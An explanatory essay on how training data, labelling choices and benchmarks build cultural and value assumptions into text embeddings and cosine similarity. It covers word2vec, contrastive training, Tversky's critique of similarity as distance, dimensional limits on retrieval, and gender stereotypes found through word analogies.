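# Cultural and value assumptions in text embeddings and semantic similarity

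## How a text becomes a point in a space

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word, sentence or document. These numbers are coordinates that place each text at a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where texts that the model treats as similar lie close together. A search engine that uses embeddings can match the query "fix my car" to a page about automobile repair, even if the two share few words. Recommendation systems and chatbots that look up documents before answering rely on the same distances. Social scientists use these distances to track attitudes across decades of newspapers.

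A model learns the coordinates from data, but people choose the texts it learns from, label examples of texts that belong together, and design the tests used to judge which models are good. Each of these decisions can introduce assumptions about culture and value into the distances between texts. "Culture" here means the habits of meaning that a community of speakers shares, including what they mention together, which distinctions they make, and what they leave unsaid because they take it for granted. "Value" means a judgement of better or worse, like the one that separates "kind" from "cruel", not a number in a list. Developers usually count languages rather than cultures, but languages are only a rough guide to cultures, since people in Lagos, Delhi and Dublin all use English.

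### Words and their company

Embeddings rest on an idea that linguists set out in the 1950s, that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. In the essay *Distributional Structure* (1954), the American linguist Zellig Harris argued that words which differ in meaning also differ in distribution, or the contexts where they occur. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" do not. The British linguist J. R. Firth summarized the idea in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Linguists now call it the distributional hypothesis.

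The distributional hypothesis suits machines well because applying it requires no dictionary or contact with the world, only a lot of text and a way to record which words appear near each other. But those patterns always depend on the particular body of text. If the newspapers in a corpus mention a neighbourhood mostly when they report crime, the neighbourhood's name will be placed near words about crime, and the calculation can't distinguish a fact about the place from a habit of the newspapers.

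In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google turned the hypothesis into a fast prediction task, word2vec. In its best-known version the program gives every word a random vector and then slides a window along the text. At each step it takes the word in the middle and tries to predict the words around it. From "the nurse checked the pulse" it gets pairs such as "nurse" with "checked". For each real pair it also draws a few words at random, say "volcano" and "invoice", and adjusts the vectors so as to increase

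log σ(v · c) + Σₖ log σ(−v · nₖ)

Here v is the vector of the middle word, c that of its real neighbour, and each nₖ that of a random word. The dot product v · c multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Each training step raises the dot product for the real neighbour and lowers it for the random words. After billions of steps, words that share the same neighbours end up in the same region, even if they never appear together. Google trained its public set of vectors on about 100 billion words of news. Researchers soon noticed that they could add and subtract these vectors, and that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

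Word vectors give each word a single position, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share one point. Averaging the word vectors in a sentence also discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same result. *Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how later models addressed these problems, starting with models such as BERT (Google, 2018), which compute a new vector for each word based on its sentence, and more recently with large language models like those behind chatbots. To get one embedding for a whole passage, developers average the word-level vectors or use the one at the end of the text, which the model computes after processing everything before it.

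### Distance and the training that shapes it

The usual score for how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The bars stand for length, and dividing by the two lengths means that only the vectors' directions affect the result. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

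Dense retrieval uses this score for search. The system embeds every document in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the documents with the highest cosine. This is often only the first stage, which cuts millions of documents down to a few candidates for a slower, more accurate model to sort. The second model never processes the documents dropped at the first stage.

A language model fresh from its ordinary training does this badly. It has learned to predict words, and nothing in that task requires a question and its answer to lie near each other. Developers therefore add contrastive training. They collect pairs of texts that they count as matching, and adjust the model so that each text lies closer to its partner than to other texts. For one query the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

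L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine between the query and its partner, each sⱼ is the cosine between the query and a wrong text, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences count. The fraction in brackets behaves like a probability that the model picks the right text.

Suppose the right passage has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, a single wrong passage has 0.6, and the temperature is 0.1. The fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶), or about 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. Training will still push the two passages a little further apart. The task is harder in real training. *Bekko Embedding* (Tateno, 2026) describes a small multilingual search model trained at a temperature of 0.03 with 8,192 pairs at a time. At that temperature, the same two passages would give a probability of 0.999, and training would hardly move them. But each query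 in the batch is compared with 8,191 wrong passages. If all of them had a cosine of 0.6, the right passage's probability would be only about 9%, with a loss of 2.4.

Most of the wrong documents are the ones paired with other queries in the same batch. They count as wrong only because nobody labelled them as right, not because a person judged them irrelevant, so some will be good answers. Tateno handles this with a rule from Qwen3 Embedding, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a supposedly wrong document scores higher than the right one by more than a set margin (0.1 in the first stage), the loss leaves it out. The half-trained model's own scores therefore decide which unlabelled documents may count as wrong.

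### The corpus

Every modern embedding model is a language model with contrastive training added, so it depends on two bodies of text, and the public rarely gets to see either. *F2LLM-v2* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the best embedding models, including Google's Gemini Embedding and Qwen3 Embedding, were released without their training data. The paper's own F2LLM-v2 models are among the best-documented exceptions. The team, from Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released eight models of different sizes along with the data and code. But these models start from Qwen3, a family of language models whose original training text Alibaba has not published.

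The contrastive data consist of 60 million samples from 157 public sources, in 282 human languages and more than 40 programming languages.

| Language | Samples in F2LLM-v2's data |
|---|---|
| English | 16,059,324 |
| Chinese | 4,280,372 |
| Russian | 3,426,943 |
| Spanish | 2,771,907 |
| Arabic | 1,402,943 |
| Dutch | 1,395,135 |
| Hindi | 1,106,611 |
| Swahili | 241,497 |
| Bengali | 87,787 |
| Yoruba | 20,139 |
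| Hausa | 8,435 |
| Cherokee | 51 |

English makes up 28.7%, Chinese 7.7% and Russian 6.1%. This is a broad mixture for the field. The data of KaLM-Embedding, another openly documented model, are 49.4% English and 44.4% Chinese, with 6.3% for all other languages. Even in the broader mixture, Dutch has sixteen times as many samples as Bengali, although Bengali has roughly ten times as many native speakers. More than thirty languages have exactly 800 samples each, which suggests that they all came from one small dataset. These include Bhojpuri and Cantonese, which each have tens of millions of speakers. Zhang and colleagues write that they followed "real-world data availability", but the amount of text available in a language on the web is more closely related to wealth and institutions than to the number of speakers. Some critics in the humanities go further and argue that the notion of similarity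 used in these systems itself derives from Anglophone corpora.

A large share of samples in a language is weak evidence that its speakers' concerns are in the data, because some of those samples are translated from English. Training runs in two stages, and the first draws 27 million samples from only seven datasets. Three concern computer code. The other four are WebFAQ (questions and answers from the help pages of websites), ParaCrawl (translations gathered from the web), CLIRMatrix (search pairs built from Wikipedia) and MMARCO. MMARCO is a machine translation of MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people typed in English into Microsoft's search engine Bing. The table counts an MMARCO sample in Hindi as Hindi, but an English-speaking Bing user asked the question and the answer came from an English web page. In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues took at most 80,000 queries from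 each source, which keeps the largest sources from dominating.

Other developers use different mixes of training data. *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) describes about 470 million pairs, among them 100 million from news sites, 100 million from Wikipedia and 23 million from Amazon reviews. Tateno's corpus has 1.15 billion pairs, and translations are the largest group at 330 million. News, encyclopedias, shopping sites and official translations recur in these lists, and each has its own register and purpose.

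### What counts as a match

A contrastively trained model treats two texts as alike if they resemble pairs that somebody labelled as matching. These labels are of quite different kinds. The table below again gives shares for F2LLM-v2, leaving out computer code, summaries, and the sorting of texts by intent or domain, which together make up about 11%.

| Kind of pair | Share | What the label places together |
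|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 35.5% | A question and a passage that answers it |
| Translation | 24.8% | A sentence and its version in another language |
| Instruction data | 11.9% | A request and a response to it |
| Title matching | 7.4% | A headline or title and the text beneath it |
| Inference | 2.9% | A sentence and one that follows from it |
| Topic classification | 2.3% | Texts filed under the same topic |
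| Paraphrase | 1.8% | Two wordings of the same content |
| Sentiment analysis | 1.6% | Texts that share a label such as "positive" |
| Rated similarity | 1.0% | Sentences that human raters scored as close |

Most of this training pairs texts, such as a question and its answer or a headline and its article, that differ in meaning but belong together for a purpose, usually search. It therefore teaches the model something closer to "would satisfy the same search" than to "has the same meaning". Sentence pairs that people scored for similarity of meaning make up 1% of the training mixture.

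The kinds also differ in how strict they are. Tateno's matching pairs range from exact translations to what Tateno calls "broad same-topic positives", such as two paragraphs of one news article or the openings of two linked Wikipedia articles. Two paragraphs of one article may well take opposite sides, with one quoting the minister and the next the opposition, but training still pulls them together. At the other extreme, one of Tateno's datasets takes a statement, changes a date or a fact, and pushes the altered version away. People chose to separate texts over a wrong date and to join them over a shared topic, and both choices make sense for search. Pairs labelled by attitude are scarcer. Sun and colleagues reviewed the usual training sets for similarity, inference and search, and found that they largely omit the speaker's stance and the social setting.

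Inference pairs come from datasets in which people marked whether one sentence follows from another. Sun and colleagues cite "A boy is jumping on a skateboard" and "The boy does a skateboarding trick". The second does not strictly follow from the first, since one can jump on a skateboard without doing a trick, but it follows well enough for someone who pictures the usual scene. Labels like this rely heavily on the labellers' own common sense.

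Language models increasingly write part of the training data for embedding models. About one in seven of Tateno's pairs, or 164 million, contain a search query that a model wrote for an existing document. One generator works from prompts that specify who is supposedly asking and whether the query should be direct, vague or full of typing errors. Another, built for speed, learned from examples that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 wrote in 21 languages, following instructions in English. Its Japanese queries therefore imitate DeepSeek's approximation of what a Japanese person would type. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) lists synthetic search pairs in 18 languages among IBM's training data, along with scraped web titles and parallel translations.

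Existing embedding models also shape how new ones are trained. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3 Embedding to find "hard negatives", passages that lie close to a query without being its labelled answer, and trained F2LLM-v2 to place them farther from the query. Tateno used another embedding model to check the made-up queries, measuring their average cosine with the source passages. Tateno acknowledges that the models used as filters have biases that may persist in the data. An assumption in an older model can therefore pass to newer ones without anyone deciding to keep it.

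### The instruction

Many recent models take a short instruction along with the text. *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024), a review of the top methods, describes the standard template, in which the user puts a one-sentence description of the task before the query and adds nothing to the documents. The same words then get different embeddings for different tasks. A sentence about a flooded village could lie near other flood reports when the instruction is to find news on the same event, and near other sad texts when the instruction is to sort by emotion.

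F2LLM-v2 follows this pattern. According to the usage notes on the Hugging Face page for one of the models, *F2LLM v2 8B*, users should add an instruction to search queries but not to documents. The instruction is optional for tasks where both texts play the same role, such as similarity and grouping, because Zhang and colleagues trained the models both with and without it.

Instructions let a user ask for the kind of similarity they want, but this solves at most part of the problem. An instruction can only draw on distinctions the model learned from its training pairs, and the document embeddings in the index normally stay fixed whatever the query asks for. A default such as "retrieve semantically similar text" also doesn't specify how the texts should be similar, so the training data determine that. Some developers don't use prompts at all. Tateno compared training with and without short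 labels that mark a text as query or document, found a difference of at most about 0.003 on the development score, and dropped them. That comparison tested only bare role labels, so it is weak evidence about full-sentence instructions.

### The benchmark

Developers choose data mixtures and training recipes by comparing scores, and most rely on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published it in 2023 with 58 datasets in eight types of task, including search, classification, grouping and rated similarity. A public leaderboard ranks the models. *MMTEB* (2025), the work of a large open collaboration, extends the benchmark to more than 500 tasks and offers ready-made selections for multilingual, Indic and European use. The benchmark remains the standard, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), published in October, reports results on 162 of its tasks.

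Leaderboards influence where developers put their effort, which has gone mostly to English. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 163 models with complete results on the English benchmark and one on the Polish benchmark. Of the 131 tasks in the multilingual benchmark, 35 were in English only. A model's rank also depends heavily on the benchmark. The largest F2LLM-v2 model ranked first for Polish, tenth for English and twenty-first for Chinese. Two months later, the same group reported in *ML-Embed* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) that a new family of models trained on the same data had set records on 9 of 17 benchmarks.

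Benchmark data also leak into training. Tateno notes that Bekko's training data include datasets related to those used to test it, and that nobody has systematically checked the overlap. Where training and test data do overlap, a high score partly measures how well a model has learned the benchmark makers' idea of a good match.

The headline score is an average over very different tasks, and reporting it to decimal places makes it look more robust than it is. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) used a language model to paraphrase, restyle, lengthen, shorten or translate the test texts, then scored the embedding models again. The average on the English datasets fell by 8.4 points, or by 4.6 without the translations. NV-Embed-v2 dropped from first place to fourth. Human raters had found the rewrites acceptable in meaning, so at least part of the original scores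 depended on the exact wording of the tests.

### Who decided that two sentences are similar

One family of tasks in the benchmark is meant to measure similarity of meaning itself. Its labels come from semantic textual similarity (STS), a series of competitions that began in 2012 under SemEval, a programme of shared tasks in computational linguistics. Raters scored pairs of sentences from 0 (no relation) to 5 (equivalent). An embedding model does well if its cosines rank the pairs in the same order as the human scores, regardless of the cosines' actual values.

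The guidelines describe each score. A 5 means that the two sentences say the same thing, as with a bird bathing in the sink and a "birdie" washing itself in the water basin. A 4 means that they differ only in unimportant details, and a 3 that they differ in something important. A 2 means that they share some details but are not equivalent, and a 1 that they share only a topic. The choice between 3 and 4 depends on what the rater finds important, which the guidelines don't define. For example, whether the consent matters in "She married at nineteen" and "She married at nineteen with her father's consent" depends on what the rater thinks a marriage is.

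The raters of the first round were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Several workers scored each pair, and the organisers kept the average. Agreement was high, with correlations around 0.9, which shows that ordinary people can use the scale consistently. But the sentences came from existing paraphrase collections and machine translation tests, and many were news or plain descriptions of video clips, where there is little to disagree about. Agreement within one pool of workers also does not show that another pool would agree with them. Surveys from those years found that most workers on the site lived in the United States or India. The published STS data give one average per pair and no information about the raters, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the same was true of the STS raters.

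Frank and Afli had new raters score a small sample of these pairs in three batches. In two batches, the new averages were within about a tenth of a point of the old ones. In the third, the new average was 2.81, compared with 2.37 for the official labels. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions, but a gap of nearly half a point on a five-point scale is a reason not to treat the old averages as fixed.

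## What a single distance can and cannot express

Those raters gave each pair of sentences a single number, as cosine similarity does. Psychologists and philosophers disputed whether one number can capture similarity long before embedding models existed. Some of their objections apply to any system that represents each text as a single point, while others apply only to certain models, and a few of those no longer apply to newer models.

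### Direction and context

A distance is the same in both directions, but Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that people's judgements of similarity are not symmetric. He asked 69 Israeli students to choose between "North Korea is similar to Red China" and the reverse, and 66 chose the first. That could be a habit of speech, so he also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round.

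Tversky explained this by treating each thing as a set of features. The similarity of a to b is then

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where A and B are the two sets and f measures how much a set of features stands out. The first term rewards shared features, the second subtracts those that only a has, and the third subtracts those that only b has. People attend more to the subject of a comparison, so α is larger than β. The students knew a lot about China, and all of it counted more heavily against the match when China came first. The function f therefore depends on what the judge happens to know.

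Cosine has no α or β, and swapping the two texts doesn't change the score. It's not clear how much this matters. *Similar and Similar Concepts*, a reply to Tversky, reports the same asymmetry for 20 predicates that people think of as symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". Equality itself is symmetrical, so at least part of the effect probably comes from the sentence, which presents one country as the standard for the other. Tversky also granted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings. Search systems are often asymmetric in practice. When only the query gets an instruction, swapping the query and the document can change the score.

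Context is harder for a fixed distance to handle. Tversky asked one group which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland for another group, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky argued that the list changes how people group the countries, and that the grouping changes which features count. A stored cosine between "Austria" and "Sweden" can't depend on whether Norway is on the list. But these figures exaggerate the effect, because some people probably chose Norway instead of Sweden, just as some in the first group had chosen Poland instead of Hungary. Sweden and Norway together got 40%, compared with 49% for Sweden alone in the first group. Over all twenty sets of countries, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

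A different experiment poses a bigger problem for representing similarity as a distance. When one group was asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. At least for people who knew them well, the two Germanys had both more similarities and more differences than Ceylon and Nepal. A single distance cannot represent both results, because it would have to place the two Germanys both closer together and further apart than the other pair.

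### The triangle inequality

Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from a to c is never more than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. For cosine similarity, the rule applies to the angles. If "bank" lies 30 degrees from a money word and 30 degrees from a river word, those two words can be at most 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.5 even if their meanings are unrelated. In general, if two of the three pairs each have cosine s (for s above zero), the third pair has a cosine of at least 2s² − 1.

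In Tversky's counterexample, based on one by William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Suppose the first coordinate stands for geography and the second for politics, with Jamaica at (1, 0), Cuba at (1, 1) and Russia at (0, 1). Cuba then has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, and Jamaica and Russia have a cosine of 0. So cosine can represent the example if moderate similarity is enough. If Cuba's cosines with the other two are both above 0.71, the cosine between Jamaica and Russia has to be positive. If they are both 0.9, it has to be at least 0.62.

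To test whether real word vectors have this problem, Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, compared word2vec and a similar model, GloVe, with a free-association experiment in which about 6,000 people responded to 5,018 cue words by writing down the first word that came to mind. Their answers break both rules. People connect "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but not "asteroid" with "buckle". For more than 85% of the pairs, one word calls up the other at least ten times as often as the reverse.

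The team tried to rescue the vectors by replacing cosine with a score that can be asymmetric, the probability of one word given another:

p(b | a) = exp(b · a) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · a)

The numerator, a dot product, is symmetric, but the denominator sums over every word in the vocabulary and differs for each starting word. This recovered part of the asymmetry, and the correlation with the human pattern reached 0.48 for GloVe but only 0.20 for word2vec. It didn't help with the triangle inequality. When the first two pairs of words were very strongly linked, the models never gave the third pair a low score, while people often did. A topic model, which describes each word by the subjects it tends to occur in, reproduced both patterns after training on only 8 million words of school reading. So the problem was where the embedding models had placed the words, and changing the formula could fix only part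 of it.

Free association differs from similarity, since people respond to "belt" with "buckle" because the two go together. Many of the violations come from words with two senses, such as "belt", and context-dependent vectors can separate those senses. This doesn't help with Cuba, which is a single country that resembles other countries in two different ways.

### Similar in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that any two things are similar in some respect, so calling them similar is uninformative unless one specifies the respect. For example, a sermon against lending at interest and a trade union leaflet against a bank share a target, but differ in their reasons and in what they propose instead of the bank. If a model gives the two texts a cosine similarity of 0.7, a user can't tell from the number which of these respects it reflects.

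A similarity score is definite because the training pairs determine which kind of similarity it measures. For most current models, that is usefulness for search, so people who read the score as closeness in meaning have a different kind of similarity in mind.

Another answer is conditional similarity, or similarity in a stated respect. In a simple version, a developer trains a map M for one respect and compares cos(Mu, Mv) instead of cos(u, v). In the toy example, a map that keeps only the first coordinate gives Jamaica and Cuba the same position. Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, did this for antonyms. "Fast" and "slow" occur in the same contexts, so raw cosines mix antonyms with synonyms. The team trained a small network on 65,292 labelled pairs to bring synonyms together and move antonyms apart, then tested it on words that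 were not in the training data. A classifier told synonyms from antonyms 67% of the time with the original word2vec vectors and 85% of the time with the new ones. The original vectors already contained much of the distinction, but their cosines did not show it.

The map needs labels, though, and labelling involves further judgements. The test data listed "easy" and "promiscuous" as synonyms, and did the same for "mother" and "father". The network placed the words in each pair far apart, so the scoring counted both results as mistakes.

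Instructions are a form of conditional similarity in which the user states in words the respect in which texts should be compared. They are more flexible than a separate map for each respect, but each stored document vector still has to work for every respect that later users ask about.

### Whose axes

A related dispute concerns who decides which respects of similarity a space contains. Paul Churchland proposed in 1979 that patterns of activity in groups of neurons are points in a vector space, and that similarity of meaning is closeness in that space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the proposal in the 1990s. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) recount the dispute and reopen it for language models in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. Fodor and Lepore mainly objected that there was no principled way to choose the axes. If one axis stands for blueness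 and another for height, somebody has to explain why these properties are basic and others are mixtures of them. They also objected that two people with different axes have no common space in which to compare their meanings. Churchland answered in 1998 with a mathematical method for comparing spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

Grindrod and colleagues reply that learned embeddings have no axes of the kind Fodor and Lepore imagined. A single coordinate in word2vec doesn't stand for anything one could name, and rotating the whole space doesn't change any of the cosines. A word's position relative to other words carries its meaning. One can therefore compare two spaces, even if they have different numbers of dimensions, by checking whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in both. The number of dimensions is a practical choice that developers can make by testing what works best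 on benchmarks.

This seems right about blueness. But the choice that Fodor and Lepore worried about now falls to the people who write the benchmarks, who must still decide which texts should be close.

The relational view has its own problem, which philosophers call instability. If a word's meaning consists of its relations to all other words, then any new text changes every meaning slightly, and no two speakers mean quite the same thing. To test how large this effect is, Grindrod and colleagues built a small model from Gertrude Stein's 522,000-word novel *The Making of Americans*, then added a Hemingway story of about 1,500 words. The neighbours of "glass" changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter", because the story takes place in a café. The neighbours of "know" stayed the same, in the same order. In a larger test, adding a 21-million-word philosophy encyclopedia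 to 143 million words of Wikipedia altered the neighbours of the rare word "atomism" but barely changed those of "can".

These examples cover only a few words, so they are more illustration than evidence. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, and it makes it less surprising that people with slightly different vocabularies can communicate. It is less encouraging for a community that uses a common word in its own way. Stein used "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway used it three times, and Hemingway's three uses did not change the word's position.

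In *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, Arseniev-Koehler (2021) traces the same view of meaning to structural linguistics, the tradition of Ferdinand de Saussure. Structuralists held that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, that one coherent system underlies the varied ways people talk, and that linguists can study this system at a single point in time. Word vectors represent meaning in much the same way, and Arseniev-Koehler asks whether four old criticisms of structuralism also apply to them.

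One criticism is that meaning also comes from bodies, objects and events. This applies only to researchers who say that a word's pattern of use *is* its meaning, not to those who say the two go together. Training on other kinds of data also changes which words are neighbours. In a word2vec model trained only on text, the neighbours of "apple" are words such as "pear" and "fruit", but when the model is also trained on sounds, they are words such as "bite" and "chew". A second criticism, that structuralists reduce too much to pairs of opposites, applies more to researchers who draw lines through the space from one pole to another than to the vectors themselves. A third, that language changes, applies more to models built in one step from word counts than to neural models, which adjust their vectors with each new passage during training.

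The remaining criticism, that meaning isn't coherent, matters most for culture. Context-dependent vectors address part of it. Arseniev-Koehler cites a finding that, on average, one fixed vector accounts for less than 5% of the variation among a word's context-dependent vectors, although on many tasks the newer context-dependent models do only slightly better. But how people understand "awesome" also depends on their age, gender and even neighbourhood. Two people can write the same sentence and mean different things by it, and a model that receives only the sentence will give both the same vector. Using more dimensions or more vectors per text would not separate the two meanings.

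### When cosine scores are arbitrary

The angle between two vectors can also depend on a scaling of the coordinates that nobody deliberately chose. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for the linear models behind some recommendation systems. Such a model gives each user and each film a vector and predicts the user's interest from their dot product. For example, if a user is at (2, 1) and two films are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the dot products are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the user's second coordinate by 10 and dividing the films' second coordinates by 10 moves the user to (2, 10) and the films to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The dot products are still 3 and 1, so the model's predictions are the same, but the cosine between the films rises to 0.98, which makes them appear nearly identical.

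Whether the vectors can be stretched this way without affecting training depends on the penalty that developers add to stop a model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies only to the products of the two sets of vectors, every such stretching is equally good. Steck and colleagues show that one of them makes every item similar only to itself. If the penalty applies to each set separately, stretching changes the penalty and the cosines are unique, though nobody has shown that they are the best measure of similarity.

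The proof covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues conjecture that deep networks have similar problems. They suggest training on cosine itself as a remedy. Most modern text embedding models do this with a contrastive loss computed from cosines, so stretching the space would change the loss. The result is therefore more of a concern for older vectors trained on dot products, including word2vec, than for current search models. Even for word2vec, training reaches only some of the solutions that are possible in theory, since otherwise its cosines would not match human ratings as well as they do.

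Word frequency also distorts cosine similarity, though less dramatically. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency went with a cosine about 0.01 lower, after allowing for how many senses the word has. A word a thousand times as common would score about 0.1 lower for the same similarity in meaning. The effect is a property of particular trained models, and a user who applies one threshold to all words will treat common and rare ones differently.

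### Which documents a search can return together

If four documents lie on a circle in the order A, B, C, D, a search for the two nearest to a query on the circle can return A with B, or B with C. It can never return A with C, because B or D is always closer to the query than one of them. In three dimensions, the documents can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a search can return any pair.

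Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. Suppose that for every group of k documents out of n, some query scores those k above all others by at least 2γ. The queries for two different groups must then lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions. It follows that

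C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups. With a million documents and a gap of 0.2, pairs need at least 12 dimensions, groups of 100 need 425, and groups of 1,000 need 3,296. Large search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000.

This limit applies to every system with one vector per text, and training cannot remove it. But it concerns *all possible* groups, and nobody needs a search engine that can return every possible set of a thousand documents from a million. The number of dimensions required also grows slowly as documents are added. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for groups of k documents out of n, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for the widest possible gap, up to a constant factor. By Weller and colleagues' bound, going from a million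 documents to a billion raises the minimum for groups of 100 only from 425 dimensions to 713.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 invented profiles such as "Jon likes Hawaiian pizza" and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has two right answers, and the answers cover nearly every pair among 46 of the profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right profiles in their first 100 results. The theorem doesn't explain most of this failure, because 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 profiles when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, without any language model. Embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions still found fewer than 60% of the answers in their top two results when they searched only those 46 profiles.

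In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations on 20 datasets. They kept each model's document vectors fixed, ignored the wording of each query, and searched for a query vector that would retrieve the right documents. On nearly every dataset, the vectors they found could retrieve at least 95% of those documents. The models' own query vectors rarely retrieved 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. The test is generous, because when a query has only a few relevant documents, a good query vector would usually exist even if the document vectors were placed at random. Still, it shows that the space had enough dimensions for these searches. By contrast, *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to too few dimensions. That share comes from sorting failures by hand, which is weaker evidence than searching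 for the missing query vector, although product catalogues may be a harder case.

If learning is the main obstacle, the groups of documents that a search can bring together are mostly those that resemble its training pairs. After extra training on LIMIT, a Qwen3 model answered the training questions perfectly but found 7% of the answers to new ones, even though its training had included every relevant profile. A community that wants to group documents in a way the training data never did would then be limited more by what the model has learned than by the geometry.

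### Several vectors per text

Multi-vector models keep one vector for each word or word piece instead of squeezing a passage into one. To score a document, the system takes each query vector, finds the document vector that matches it best, and adds up the results:

S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

This score avoids several of the older objections. It is asymmetric, because it penalises a document for lacking something in the query but not for containing something extra. This is close to Tversky's formula with β set to zero. The score also need not satisfy the triangle inequality, since a document about Cuba can match one query on geography and another on politics.

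On LIMIT, a multi-vector model with the same kind of extra training found 99.8% of the answers to new questions. The test favors such models, though, because the questions repeat words from the profiles. Keyword search also came close to a perfect score, but its score on the small version fell by nearly 90% when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the profiles with synonyms. The score for Qwen3's single vectors fell by 39%. Multi-vector search also takes more storage, and developers have seldom tried it on queries that need instructions or reasoning.

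The most accurate method in these tests did not use a distance. Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it answered every question correctly. A model that processes the question and the documents together can reassess them in each context, as Tversky's students did. But such a model is far too slow for the first stage of a large search, so a faster method, often with one vector per text, still selects the documents it receives.

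## Stereotypes and social class in word vectors

A researcher can compare words in one respect, such as gender or wealth, by drawing a line through the vector space from one pole to the other and scoring each word by its position along that line. Computer scientists began using these semantic directions around 2016 to look for stereotypes in word vectors trained on English text, and sociologists soon used them to study social class. Search engines have since moved to newer models, but many social scientists still use word vectors for measurement. The main reason, according to *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026), is that a word vector has one position and neighbours that a person can read, while vectors from newer models mix meaning with signals from syntax, punctuation and capital letters.

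### Analogies

The early evidence came from word arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied this arithmetic to occupations, using word vectors that Google had trained on news articles. "Computer programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" gave "homemaker", and "doctor" minus "father" plus "mother" gave "nurse". These stereotypes appeared even though the articles were written by professional journalists, who might be expected to avoid the cruder ones.

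The team had a program search for pairs of words whose difference ran nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he", rather than relying on hand-picked examples. Ten American workers on Mechanical Turk judged each of the top 150 pairs. For 72 pairs, such as "queen" and "king", at least half the workers accepted the pairing as appropriate. At least half saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including "sewing" with "carpentry" and "nurse" with "surgeon".

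The "homemaker" example is flawed, though, because the usual program for solving analogies never returns any of the three words in the question. It can't answer that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed this rule. The top answer then became "computer programmer" in the programmer example and "king" in the "queen" example. "Man" and "woman" share most of their contexts, so the difference between their vectors is small, and adding it to "king" usually leaves the result closer to "king" than to any other word. The rule improves results for the method as a whole, not only for the sexist examples, since accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 74% to 21% without it.

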